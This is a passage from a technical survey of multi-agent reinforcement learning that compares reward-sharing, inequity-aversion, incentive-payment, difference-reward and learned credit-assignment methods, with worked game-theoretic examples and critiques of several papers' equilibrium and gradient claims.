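Larger games have no payoff table for calculating this limit. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates it by training selfish agents first and then raising the exchanged share until their behaviour changes. The estimate could depend on what the agents have already learned. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, once a pair has settled on playing safe, neither agent gains by switching to hunting alone at any sharing weight, although a new pair with the same weight might learn to hunt.

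### Sharing in learned stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that in every two-action stag hunt, the more weight an agent gives its partner's reward, the less confident it needs to be that its partner will hunt for hunting to be the better choice. They write the reward as (1 − α)rᵢ + αrⱼ, so their α of 0.5 corresponds to w = 1. They mostly avoid values of α above 0.5, because an agent that weights its partner's reward above its own may lower its own reward without raising the total.

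The first experiment used policy-gradient learners in a stag hunt that gave each agent 2 if both hunted, 1 for playing safe, and a varying payoff for hunting alone. If a lone hunter loses 8, a selfish agent must be 90% confident that its partner will hunt before hunting is worthwhile. A fully prosocial agent, which values its partner's reward as much as its own, needs only 45% confidence. Making the learners prosocial made them more likely to end up hunting but did not guarantee it. Making only one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

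A single sharing agent can help because its partner learns from its behaviour. Suppose each agent receives 4 when both hunt, 3 for playing safe and 0 for hunting alone. The sharer hunts if its partner hunts more than 37.5% of the time, while the selfish partner hunts only if the sharer does so more than 75% of the time. If both start at 50%, the sharer moves towards hunting and the partner moves towards safety. The result depends on whether the sharer's hunting rate reaches 75% before the partner's falls below 37.5%. In the meantime, the sharer often hunts alone for an original reward of 0 while its partner receives 3.

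That risk is temporary if the partner adapts. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that an agent should play selfishly if its partner is not adaptive enough to learn to hunt. They also warn that a lone prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma, a game where selfish choices leave the group worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, exploitation is certain at equilibrium. A selfish partner always defects, and a fully sharing agent still cooperates because it learns from its partner's 5, which is more than the 2 it would learn from if both defected.

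With five agents, the effect of one prosocial agent depended on who played whom. On a star network, a prosocial centre greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted, because each of the four outer agents played only with the centre. When everyone played with everyone, a single prosocial agent had little influence, because it was only one of each other agent's four partners.

Sharing also failed in a weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Every player receives a multiple A of the lowest effort and loses 1 for each unit of its own effort. Five prosocial agents, which each gave weight to the group's average reward, coordinated poorly even when A was high. If an agent weighs that average equally with its own reward, an extra unit of effort lowers its reward by 0.6 instead of 1, and it still gains A if the lowest effort rises by one. But if the other four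 choose at random, the chance that all of them choose at least 3 is only 1 in 16, so high effort usually achieves nothing.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained deep networks on four two-player games. In three of them, the agents moved on a 5 × 5 grid:

- In a stag hunt, plants were worth 1 each and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it together. An agent that did so alone lost points.
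- In a harvesting game, a young plant gave 1 to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 to both.
- In an escalation game, the agents earned 1 each for every marked square they entered together. If one left the path, the other paid a penalty that grew with the length of their streak.

The fourth was a version of the video game Pong with a similar escalating penalty, learned from screen images over 380,000 games. Prosocial rewards helped pairs reach the better outcomes in all four games, but by varying amounts. Making only one agent prosocial helped in the harvesting game, where agents moving at random often land on mature plants and a partner can easily learn to wait. It helped little in the grid stag hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. That agent tends to step on the stag before its partner arrives, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. When both agents were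 prosocial, each also had a reason to protect its partner from the penalty.

Sharing rewards can also slow learning. If an agent's actions hardly affect the others, their rewards mostly add noise to its own. This noise grows with the number of agents. The choice between adding the group's average reward and adding its sum also matters more with more agents, because a large sum can outweigh an agent's own reward.

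### Penalties for inequality

An agent can also respond to the difference between its reward and those of others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which agent i, one of N, learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

Here e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less, and the sums run over the other agents. The weight α penalises an agent for falling behind and β for being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy and guilt respectively. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

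In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the rule gives a lone defector 5 − 5β and its victim −5α. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if β is at least 0.4. Mutual defection remains one at any β, because an agent that cooperates alone gets at most 0 and would do better by defecting. For the same reason, the rule does not create equilibria in which only one agent cooperates, as partial sharing does. With β = 0.05, a lone defector still gets 4.75, so defection stays dominant.

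The small β could work in longer games because the agent is penalized repeatedly for the same lead. If the running total keeps 97.5% of its value per step, a lead of one apple over everyone else brings a penalty of 0.05 on the first step and about 2 in total, before discounting, which is more than the reward for the apple.

Hughes and colleagues tested the rule on two games for five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, and clearing waste earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

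Ordinary learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of five guilty agents regularly cleaned and the group collected many apples, but it helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five made the group's harvesting sustainable by fining agents that took too much, though the fines used up much of the group's gains. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalties, the benefits disappeared, which suggests that the penalties work by linking a selfish act to a consequence that would otherwise come much later.

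Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so nearly every agent in the group has to be guilty. They also had to choose the weights and the mixture of agents by hand.

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used evolution to choose the weights instead. A small neural network turned all five players' recent rewards into an extra reward for each agent. In Cleanup, groups without these networks ended up with no reward, and groups did no better when each agent evolved its own network for its own success and played with random partners. When all five players shared one network, selected for the group's total reward, they did as well as the hand-designed inequity-averse agents.

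The evolved weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, rewarding agents when others received rewards was enough. In Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign, which may have discouraged agents from letting others take too much. A sharing weight that suits one game may therefore be wrong for another.

### Learning to pay other agents

Agents can also learn what to pay one another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a policy for acting and a separate function for rewarding others. Their method, LIO, repeats the following steps:

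1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its original reward plus any payments from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy using this total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent calculates how its payments changed the others' updates, and adjusts its payments to raise its own original return, minus a cost for paying.

An ordinary learner with an extra action for giving rewards finds this difficult, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

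Yang and colleagues designed a game called Escape Room to test this. With two players, one must pull a lever and receive a reward of −1 so that the other can leave through a door and get 10. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best total of 9, while ordinary policy-gradient agents had negative totals. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, two LIO agents learned to cooperate almost all the time.

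When one LIO agent met an ordinary learner, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. Before counting the payment, the LIO agent's reward was close to 0 and the ordinary learner's was close to −3, which is worse for the learner than mutual defection. If the payment was 1.1 per round and was deducted from the LIO agent's reward, the two would end up with −1.1 and −1.9, and both would be better off than with mutual defection. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

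In a simplified two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. The pair's total reward came close to that of a centrally trained team and exceeded that of ordinary actor-critic agents, which combine a policy with learned value estimates. *D3C* (2020) disputes the comparison with actor-critic agents, reporting that its own reached the maximum total in the same game without giving each other rewards. The game may therefore be too easy to show that LIO helps.

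LIO also changes the game during training, because each adjustment to the rewards agents give each other can alter the equilibria. Yang and colleagues call analyzing this process an open problem. Agents can also come to reward the wrong actions. Late in training, a harvesting agent started to reward a test partner that fired its cleaning beam and missed, probably because the harvester's usual partner no longer missed.

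### Rewarding reciprocity

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) criticise unconditional reward sharing because an agent that shares has no way to influence a partner that does not. Their agents, called Reciprocators, get an extra reward for returning good or bad treatment through the ordinary actions of the game.

A Reciprocator estimates how much each of its partner's actions changed the Reciprocator's expected return, compared with what the partner would do on average. It estimates its own effect on the partner in the same way. It keeps a balance B, which rises with the partner's effect on the Reciprocator and falls with the Reciprocator's effect on the partner. The extra reward at each step is the previous balance times the Reciprocator's current effect on its partner.

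If the balance is 2 and the Reciprocator raises its partner's expected return by 1.5, it gets an extra reward of 3. If it lowers that return by 1.5, it loses 3. If the balance is −2, the signs reverse, so the Reciprocator gets extra reward for harming its partner. This gives a partner that maximizes only its own original reward a reason to treat the Reciprocator well.

Zhou and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. It included LOLA, which anticipates its opponent's next update, and MFOS, which learns from many repeated training runs how to influence an opponent's learning. The average rewards included:

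| Agent | Its reward against an ordinary learner | The ordinary learner's reward | Its reward against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.09 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 | −1.01 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator brought the ordinary learner close to full cooperation, in which each agent receives −1. MFOS scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator when they played each other, −0.98 to −1.06.

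Reciprocators also played Coins, a game in which an agent gets 1 for collecting any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Two Reciprocators soon learned to collect mainly their own coins and earned about 8 per 32 steps. A Reciprocator also taught an ordinary learner to leave more of the Reciprocator's coins alone.

Cooperation with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable when the agents learned from sampled play. Once the partner cooperated predictably, its actions matched what the Reciprocator expected, so the balance stopped growing. The original reward then dominated, and the Reciprocator began to defect. The partner responded by defecting more, the extra reward pushed the Reciprocator back to cooperation, and the cycle started again.

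### When the rewards change scale

A fixed payment works only if it is large enough compared with the original rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with MATE, an earlier method in which agents acknowledge good treatment with tokens of fixed value x. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, MATE needs x to be at least 1. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but x has to be at least 10. LIO has a similar limit because its payments have a maximum, which Yang and colleagues set to 3 in this game.

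A sharing weight does not have this problem, because w·rⱼ scales with the rewards. The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 stay the same if the designer multiplies every payoff by ten or adds a constant. The same is true of the weights in inequity aversion.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange reward differences. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current training epoch and replies with the difference. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own reward.

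Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The defector sends 5, and the cooperator, whose average payoff is 0, replies with −5. The defector then learns from a reward of 0 and the cooperator from a reward of 5. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3 and mutual defection still gives each 1, so cooperation is now the best choice whatever the partner does.

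This calculation assumes the exploitation has lasted long enough to bring the victim's average down to 0. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, a first betrayal lowers that average only to 2.7. The defector then learns from 2.7 instead of the 3 it would have received for cooperating, so the penalty for a single betrayal is only 0.3.

In the steady state, DRIVE makes a lone defector and its victim swap rewards, so each learns only from the other's reward. That suits a prisoner's dilemma but not every game. Suppose an agent can give its partner 1 by losing 10 itself. If only one agent keeps doing this, it learns from 1 and its partner learns from −10. By the same calculation, both agents would learn to make the sacrifice and end up with −9 each, when they could have had 0 by doing nothing. Full sharing would not cause this, because each sacrifice lowers their combined reward by 9.

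Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE on the prisoner's dilemma, on Coins with two and four agents, and on a version of Harvest with twelve agents, with 20 runs per experiment. With unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the larger games, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then multiplied the rewards by a factor that rose steadily from 1 to 5, shrank towards zero, or started at 10 and went up in steps. DRIVE's learning curves hardly changed under these three schedules. When a fourth schedule made the rewards oscillate, DRIVE's cooperation dipped as they neared zero but soon recovered.

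MATE maintained cooperation only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and in some other cases it did worse than ordinary learners. LIO handled every change in four-player Coins but did worse elsewhere. Inequity aversion failed in the prisoner's dilemma before any rescaling, as the arithmetic for β = 0.05 would suggest, so that failure does not show sensitivity to scale.

DRIVE depends on every agent following the protocol honestly. A defector that does not send its reward avoids the penalty and keeps its reward of 5. Altmann and colleagues argue that it gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of reciprocity. In the two-player game, however, mutual cooperation brings no extra reward that it could lose, so an agent free to choose would do best to defect and not send its reward. An agent can also gain by lying. If two agents cooperate and one falsely reports an average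 of 0, it learns from a reward of 6 and its honest partner learns from 0. The method is therefore better suited to agents whose designer controls the protocol than to agents with different owners.

### Which reward should count as success

Researchers judge reward-sharing methods, like other shaping methods, by the original rewards or by direct measures of cooperation. They disagree on whose rewards to count and which partners to test with.

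The best agent in the tournament depends on whether agents are ranked by their own reward or by the pair's total. Against an ordinary learner, MFOS gets the highest reward for itself, −0.65, but the Reciprocator gets the highest total for the pair, −2.09 compared with −2.53 for MFOS. An agent with full sharing would cooperate with a partner that always defects, because the total would be −3 instead of the −4 from mutual defection. The sharer itself would get −3, the worst payoff in the game.

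Hughes and colleagues argue that no single number describes a group with mixed interests, and they report equality and sustainability as well as the group's total reward. In Harvest, the envious agents look much more successful when measured by apples eaten than by total reward, because only total reward includes the fines. Their equality measure is also inadequate on its own, because it gives mutual defection a perfect score of 1, the same as mutual cooperation, while the outcome where one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0 scores 0.5.

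The disagreement over partners depends partly on who builds the agents. Altmann and colleagues treat changing the payoffs to make cooperation rational as ordinary reward design, which is reasonable if one designer controls the whole group. Zhou and colleagues want agents that can cope with partners they do not control, and testing reward-sharing agents only with each other proves little about that. They concede that when both agents are Reciprocators, the extra rewards arguably turn the dilemma into a cooperative game. Their results against ordinary learners are more convincing because those partners still learn from the original rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer also measured what their own agent earned beside a selfish one, but they did so in stag hunts, where a selfish partner has its own reasons to cooperate.

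## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

When a team shares one reward, its members have no conflict of interest, but each agent has trouble telling how much its own actions contributed. Suppose 100 agents each choose between an action that adds 1 to the team's score and one that adds nothing. If 99 of them choose at random, their total has a standard deviation of about 5, which is five times the effect of the remaining agent's choice. That agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the gap between the two average scores was twice its standard error.

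Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policy-gradient methods have the same problem, because the variance of each agent's update grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. This is right if the agents' contributions vary independently, as they do here, but the variance grows faster if the contributions rise and fall together.

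### Subtracting what the others achieved

The difference reward removes this noise by subtracting the score the team would have had without the agent:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z is the joint state and action, G is the team's score, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution. In the example, Dᵢ is always 1 for the useful action and 0 for the other, so an agent can identify the useful action after trying each once. Amato traces the idea to papers by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001 and by Agogino and Tumer in 2004. A designer can compute G(z₋ᵢ) by leaving the agent out or by replacing its action with a default, such as standing still.

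In a game that lasts one step, difference rewards preserve every agent's best responses. If the others play a₋ᵢ and agent i switches from action a to action b, then

Dᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) = G(b, a₋ᵢ) − G(a, a₋ᵢ),

because the subtracted term depends only on what the others do. The agent gains or loses exactly as much as the team, so the game has the same Nash equilibria as under the team reward.

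The bad equilibria remain too, and the good ones are still hard to find. In the climbing game, using the safe action a2 as the default lowers agent A's average payoff against a random partner by 3.67 for every action. The differences between these averages don't change, so A still starts by choosing a2.

### The beach problem

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested difference rewards on a problem in which 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach. Half of them start at a hotel on the second section and half at one on the fourth. In the one-step version, each agent stays where it is or moves to an adjacent section, and the episode ends. A section with x agents is worth

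L(x) = x·e^(−x/7),

and the team's score is the sum over the five sections. A section is worth most, about 2.58, when it holds 7 agents. With 20 agents it is worth 1.15, and with 72 almost nothing.

Since there are far more agents than good places, the team does best by sacrificing one section. If 72 agents crowd into the middle and 7 go to each of the others, the score is 10.30. Now suppose one agent leaves the crowd for a full section:

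| Reward the agent learns from | Stays in the crowd | Moves to a full section | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (value of its own section) | 0.0025 | 2.5513 | +2.55 |
| Team | 10.3031 | 10.2795 | −0.024 |
| Difference | −0.0003 | −0.0239 | −0.024 |

With local rewards, agents therefore keep leaving the crowd. They are in equilibrium with 20 agents in each section, where the team scores only 5.74. The team reward gives the right incentive, but 0.024 is a tiny part of a score above 10. If three other agents stray into three different full sections in the same episode, they lower the score by about 0.07, three times as much as this agent's own mistake. The difference reward includes the same loss of 0.024 but leaves out the losses caused by the other agents.

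In the experiments, agents with local rewards did poorly, agents with the team reward did significantly better, and agents with difference rewards did significantly better still. But difference rewards don't rule out a mediocre result. If the two outermost sections hold 40 and 39 agents and the other three hold 7 each, the score is 8.01, and no agent can raise it by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium under both the team reward and the difference reward.

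### When an agent's actions affect the others later

The one-step argument depends on the agent being unable to affect the subtracted term, but over several steps it may be able to. Suppose agent 1 can open a door at the first step, which gives the team a reward of −1. If the door is open, agent 2 walks through at the second step and the team receives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, opening the door is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the team reward, and leaving it closed is worth 0.

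If agent 1 now receives a difference reward at each step, with doing nothing as its default, it gets −1 for opening the door. At the second step the door is already open, so the team earns the 10 whatever agent 1 does then, and agent 1's difference reward is 0. Opening the door therefore earns agent 1 a total of −1, so it leaves the door closed, and the best equilibrium of the original game is no longer an equilibrium.

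The discounted sum of the difference rewards is the team's return minus

Σ γᵗ G(z₋ᵢ at step t).

This sum is harmless if agent i cannot affect the other agents' later states or actions. In the door game, agent 1 can raise it by 9 by helping, and the subtraction cancels the benefit. A designer could avoid this by replaying the whole episode without agent 1, which gives a return of 0 and a difference of 8. That requires a simulator that reproduces how the others would have acted. It also produces only one number for the whole episode, which doesn't identify which of agent 1's actions mattered.

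Mannion, Duggan and Howley prove in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* that difference rewards preserve the order of an agent's rewards in every state, and infer that they also preserve Nash equilibria. The door game meets their condition, since opening brings less immediate reward than waiting in the first state under both reward schemes, and agent 1's action does not affect its reward in the second state under either. The equilibrium still disappears under difference rewards because it depends on returns over both steps.

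Devlin, Yliniemi and their colleagues acknowledge that difference rewards must change the equilibria in at least one domain, since they are not potential-based. Their experiments could not show this because the agents in both test problems choose actions based only on their own position, so one agent's moves do not affect where the others go during an episode.

### Two combinations with potentials

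Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) keeps the team reward and uses the score without agent i as that agent's potential. Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) adds a handwritten potential to the difference reward.

| Method | Term added to the team reward | What the designer needs | Equilibria it preserves |
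|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | −G(s′₋ᵢ) | The score without agent i | Those of the team reward, if the agent cannot influence the others' later behaviour |
| CaP | γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ) | The score without agent i | Those of the team reward |
| DRiP | −G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | The score without agent i and a useful potential Φ | Those of the difference reward |

CaP's potential changes as the other agents move, but the theorem on changing potentials still applies as long as the final potential is zero. In the door game, CaP would therefore keep the equilibrium in which agent 1 opens the door. DRiP would not, because its difference reward removes that equilibrium and its potential cannot restore it.

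Mannion and colleagues point out that computing the score without agent i requires the exact formula for the team's score, knowledge of every agent's state and action, and a central mechanism that sends each agent its own feedback. CaP doesn't need a handwritten potential, but it still has all of these requirements.

CaP also does not remove noise the way a difference reward does. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives G(s′) + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ), which counts what the others achieve in the new state nearly twice. The next step's reward subtracts the added part. Devlin and colleagues argue that CaP helps by encouraging agents to be in states where the others do well. In the one-step beach problem, CaP significantly outperformed the plain team reward but did worse than the team reward with a handwritten potential. With five steps per episode, CaP did better than the team reward with the handwritten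 potential.

DRiP did best in every comparison of the main methods. In the one-step beach problem, it converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. A method counted as converged once ten consecutive episodes were all within 5% of its own average over its last 150 episodes, so the figure does not compare how soon the two methods reached the same score.

The potential used for this result also encoded most of the solution. It assigned seven agents to each of four sections and 72 to the middle one, which is the best allocation. Its value was 10 when an agent was in its assigned section and 0 otherwise. An agent in a full section has a difference reward of only about 0.03, so at first the potential dominates what it learns.

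Less informative potentials are a fairer guide to what a designer could expect. One encouraged all the agents to go to the middle section, another encouraged them to spread out evenly, and a third encouraged them to join sections that were slightly overcrowded. The third made the final result worse, whether it was added to the team reward or to difference rewards. Even so, agents that combined it with difference rewards did as well in the end as agents that combined the team reward with the potential that worked best with it.

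The gain of 196% comes from a different problem. Four agents start near the centre of a 100 × 100 grid and try to observe four points of interest near the corners. An agent gets a full view of a point from up to two cells away. Beyond that, the view weakens with the square of the distance, and past ten cells the agent sees nothing. Only the best view of each point counts towards the team's score. DRiP used the distance from the centre as its potential, and its agents scored nearly three times as much as agents with difference rewards alone.

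This potential contained no information about where the points were or which was most valuable, so the result is stronger evidence for DRiP than the beach speed-up. It also shows that difference rewards can make an agent's reward clearer but cannot supply a signal where the team reward gives none. When the agents are far from every point, the team's score is 0 with or without any one of them, so each agent's difference reward is also 0.

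On this large grid, agents with local rewards even outperformed agents with difference rewards, probably because the difference reward is sparser. If two agents observe a point worth 5 from distances of 3 and 4, their local rewards are 0.56 and 0.31. Their difference rewards are 0.24 and 0, so the farther agent gets no reward even if this is its first success. On a 10 × 10 grid, where agents find the points more easily, the two rewards worked equally well.

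### Several objectives

A team may also have goals that conflict. Mannion and colleagues extended the one-step beach problem with a second objective, an even mixture of two types of agent in each section. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome improves one objective without making the other worse. The researchers calculated all such outcomes in advance, 12 for a version with 50 agents and 19 for one with 100, and then counted how many each method found:

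| Reward | 50 agents (of 12) | 100 agents (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 | 16 |
| Team, with a potential for the middle section | 10 | 0 |
| Team, with a potential for an even spread | 1 | 0 |
| Team | 0 | 0 |
| Local | 0 | 0 |

An outcome counted as found if it occurred in any of 50 runs of 10,000 episodes each, so the table shows which outcomes the agents came across, not how many they learned to repeat. The hypervolume is a better sign of consistent performance. It measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of outcomes covers. In the larger version, difference rewards produced an average hypervolume of 3.32 per run out of a possible 3.35, compared with 2.16 for the team reward.

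Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers scaled the objectives. They computed difference rewards for each objective separately, divided each by its own range, and weighted the two equally. These ranges differ from those of the team scores, so the trade-off between objectives differs too. In the smaller version, one unit of mixture counted as much as 9.6 units of capacity in the team reward, but 6.3 in the difference reward. The two groups of agents were therefore pursuing somewhat different goals, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing noise.

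### Estimating the score without the agent

If the designer has no formula for the score, a neural network can estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) did this with COMA, a method in which a shared evaluator learns the value Q(s, a) of each joint action. Each agent's policy then learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ),

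where the sum runs over the actions b that agent i could have taken. This is the value of what the agent did minus the average value of what it might have done, with the others' actions held fixed.

COMA can handle the door game because Q includes later rewards. Opening the door has a value of 8 and leaving it closed has a value of 0. If agent 1 opens it half the time, the average is 4. COMA subtracts this average, so the agent learns from +4 for opening and −4 for not opening. The average does not depend on the action the agent takes, so subtracting it does not bias the policy gradient, as Amato explains. COMA thus changes only how noisy the agents' learning is, not the game's rewards.

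All of this assumes that Q is accurate, even for joint actions the agents have hardly ever tried. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, consider that too difficult with more than a few agents, partly because Q changes whenever the policies do. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the same subtraction to the immediate reward R instead:

ΔRᵢ = R(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | s) R(s, b, a₋ᵢ).

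The agent then learns from the discounted sum of these differences over the rest of the episode. If R is unknown, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict it, which is an ordinary prediction problem with a fixed target.

The experiments used teams of three to eight agents on a 10 × 10 grid. In one task the agents spread out over landmarks, and in the other they kept a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.Reinforce, which used the true reward function, learned good policies throughout. Dr.ReinforceR nearly matched it in the prey task but fell behind in the landmark task as the team grew, when its reward predictions for rarely visited situations became less accurate. COMA learned the landmark task with three agents, but in the prey task it did worse than independent learners with five or more.

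Castellini and colleagues also claim that Dr.Reinforce has the same expected policy gradient as the team reward. In their proof, they treat everything they subtract as independent of the agent's current action, but the later terms depend on later states, which that action can change. At each later step, the agent draws its action from the same policy that the formula averages over, so the difference reward for that step is zero on average, whatever state the agent has reached. Only the current step's difference remains, so in expectation the agent learns as if its discount factor were 0.

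In the door game, an agent that opens the door half the time would therefore learn from an average signal of −0.5 for opening and +0.5 for not opening. This problem could not appear in the landmark task, because each good move there brings an agent closer to a landmark and immediately improves the reward.

Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, show that subtracting the average only for the current step leaves the policy gradient unchanged, while subtracting it for later steps generally does not. They propose a compromise, in which the reward l steps ahead becomes

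rₜ₊ₗ − βˡ⁺¹ × (average reward over agent i's possible actions at that step).

This is the ordinary team reward when β = 0 and the full difference reward when β = 1. In the door game with β = 0.9, the later reward of 10 shrinks to 1.9, and opening the door is still better than waiting by 0.71. With β = 0.95, opening the door is worse by 0.12. A β only slightly above a safe value can therefore reverse a decision whose benefit comes later.

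Li and colleagues found that the best β depends on the task. In a matrix game for 16 agents, where only one agent's action matters at each step and no action affects later rewards, more subtraction always helped. In three tasks where agents had to position themselves on a plane, β = 1 learned quickly but usually ended up performing worse than β = 0.95, and sometimes worse than β = 0. On nine StarCraft maps, both β = 1 and COMA's formula were unstable and performed poorly. The best β was 0.6 on the hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest.

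Li and colleagues blame the StarCraft results mainly on errors in the estimated rewards and values. This explanation is plausible for COMA, whose formula is unbiased when Q is correct. Better estimates would not be enough for β = 1, because that method leaves out delayed effects even when given the exact reward function. The 2017 paper reported that COMA clearly outperformed other actor-critic methods in StarCraft, but those methods were earlier and weaker. Others have since estimated contributions without predicting the team's score. MARS-RA, for example, uses a multimodal model.

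### Dividing a late reward over agents and time steps

If the team's reward arrives only at the end of an episode, the learners have to work out which steps mattered as well as which agents. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues introduced a method for both, TAR², which Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, developed further. A neural network looks back over the finished episode τ and divides its return R(τ) into shares:

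rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's weight at step t) × (weight of step t) × R(τ).

The step weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step, so the shares add up to the original return. For example, if a team of two earns a return of 10, an agent with 80% of the credit for a step weighted 0.3 receives 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for that step.

Both papers claim that adding these shares to the original reward is a form of potential-based shaping and so preserves the optimal policy. They define the potential at step t as the sum of the agent's shares so far. With γ = 1, the difference between successive potentials is the next share. But this potential depends on the return at the end of the episode and on weights that the network computes from the final outcome, so the same state can have different potentials in different episodes.

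A more serious problem is that the potential at the end of the episode equals the agent's whole share of the return, while the theorem requires it to be zero. If the designer enforced that rule, the agent would lose everything it had received. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to increase its share.

For example, suppose agent 1 chooses between two plans. The first earns the team 10, and the network credits agent 1 with half of that. The second earns 8, and the network credits agent 1 with 90%. When the credited share is added to the original reward, agent 1 gets 10 + 5 = 15 for the first plan and 8 + 7.2 = 15.2 for the second, which is worse for the team. The rules for the weights allow this, and it could easily happen if the worse plan depends more on agent 1.

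The same example contradicts a second claim, that TAR² preserves the direction of every policy-gradient update. According to the proof, an agent's total share is δ(τ)R(τ), where δ(τ) is between 0 and 1, so δ(τ) changes only the size of the update. That would be true if δ were the same for every episode, but here it is 0.5 for the better plan and 0.9 for the other. Making the better plan 10 percentage points more likely raises the team's expected return by 0.2 but lowers agent 1's expected share by 0.22, so the two gradients point in opposite directions.

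The guarantee does hold, with γ = 1, if each agent's total share is a fixed fraction of every return. The network could still vary when an agent receives credit within an episode, but could not give it a larger share in one episode than in another. The simplest such scheme splits the return equally across all agents and steps. Kapoor and colleagues included it in the 2025 experiments, where agents trained with it stopped improving early.

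TAR² may still be useful without the guarantee. The 2024 paper tested it on a battle of five marines against six in a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark. When the game's frequent rewards were withheld until the end of the episode, TAR² outperformed every alternative except training on the original frequent rewards. The 2025 paper used three such battles and three football scenarios, and TAR² reached higher returns than two earlier learned methods, AREL and STAS. In football, it matched or exceeded training on the best frequent rewards.

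These results measure reward per agent rather than how often the team won, so they are only indirect evidence about the original goal in games where the two can diverge. The 2025 version also added several components, and removing any of them made learning slower or less stable. One component lets the network see the final outcome when it assigns credit. This clearly improved performance, but it is also one reason the shares do not come from a potential on states.

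## Shaping rewards learned during training

A designer who has no good potential function and no formula for each agent's contribution can have a program learn the shaping reward while the agents train. The program learns from the agents' behaviour, which changes in turn as the reward changes. Each agent therefore has to adapt to changes in its own reward as well as in its partners' behaviour.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

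Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, developed a method of this kind for a single agent, called SORS. It compares stretches of experience, called trajectories, by how much original reward they earned. A neural network gives each state and action a learned reward, and R(τ) is the discounted sum of these rewards along trajectory τ. The program turns the sums into a probability that τ₁ is the better trajectory:

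P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / [exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)]

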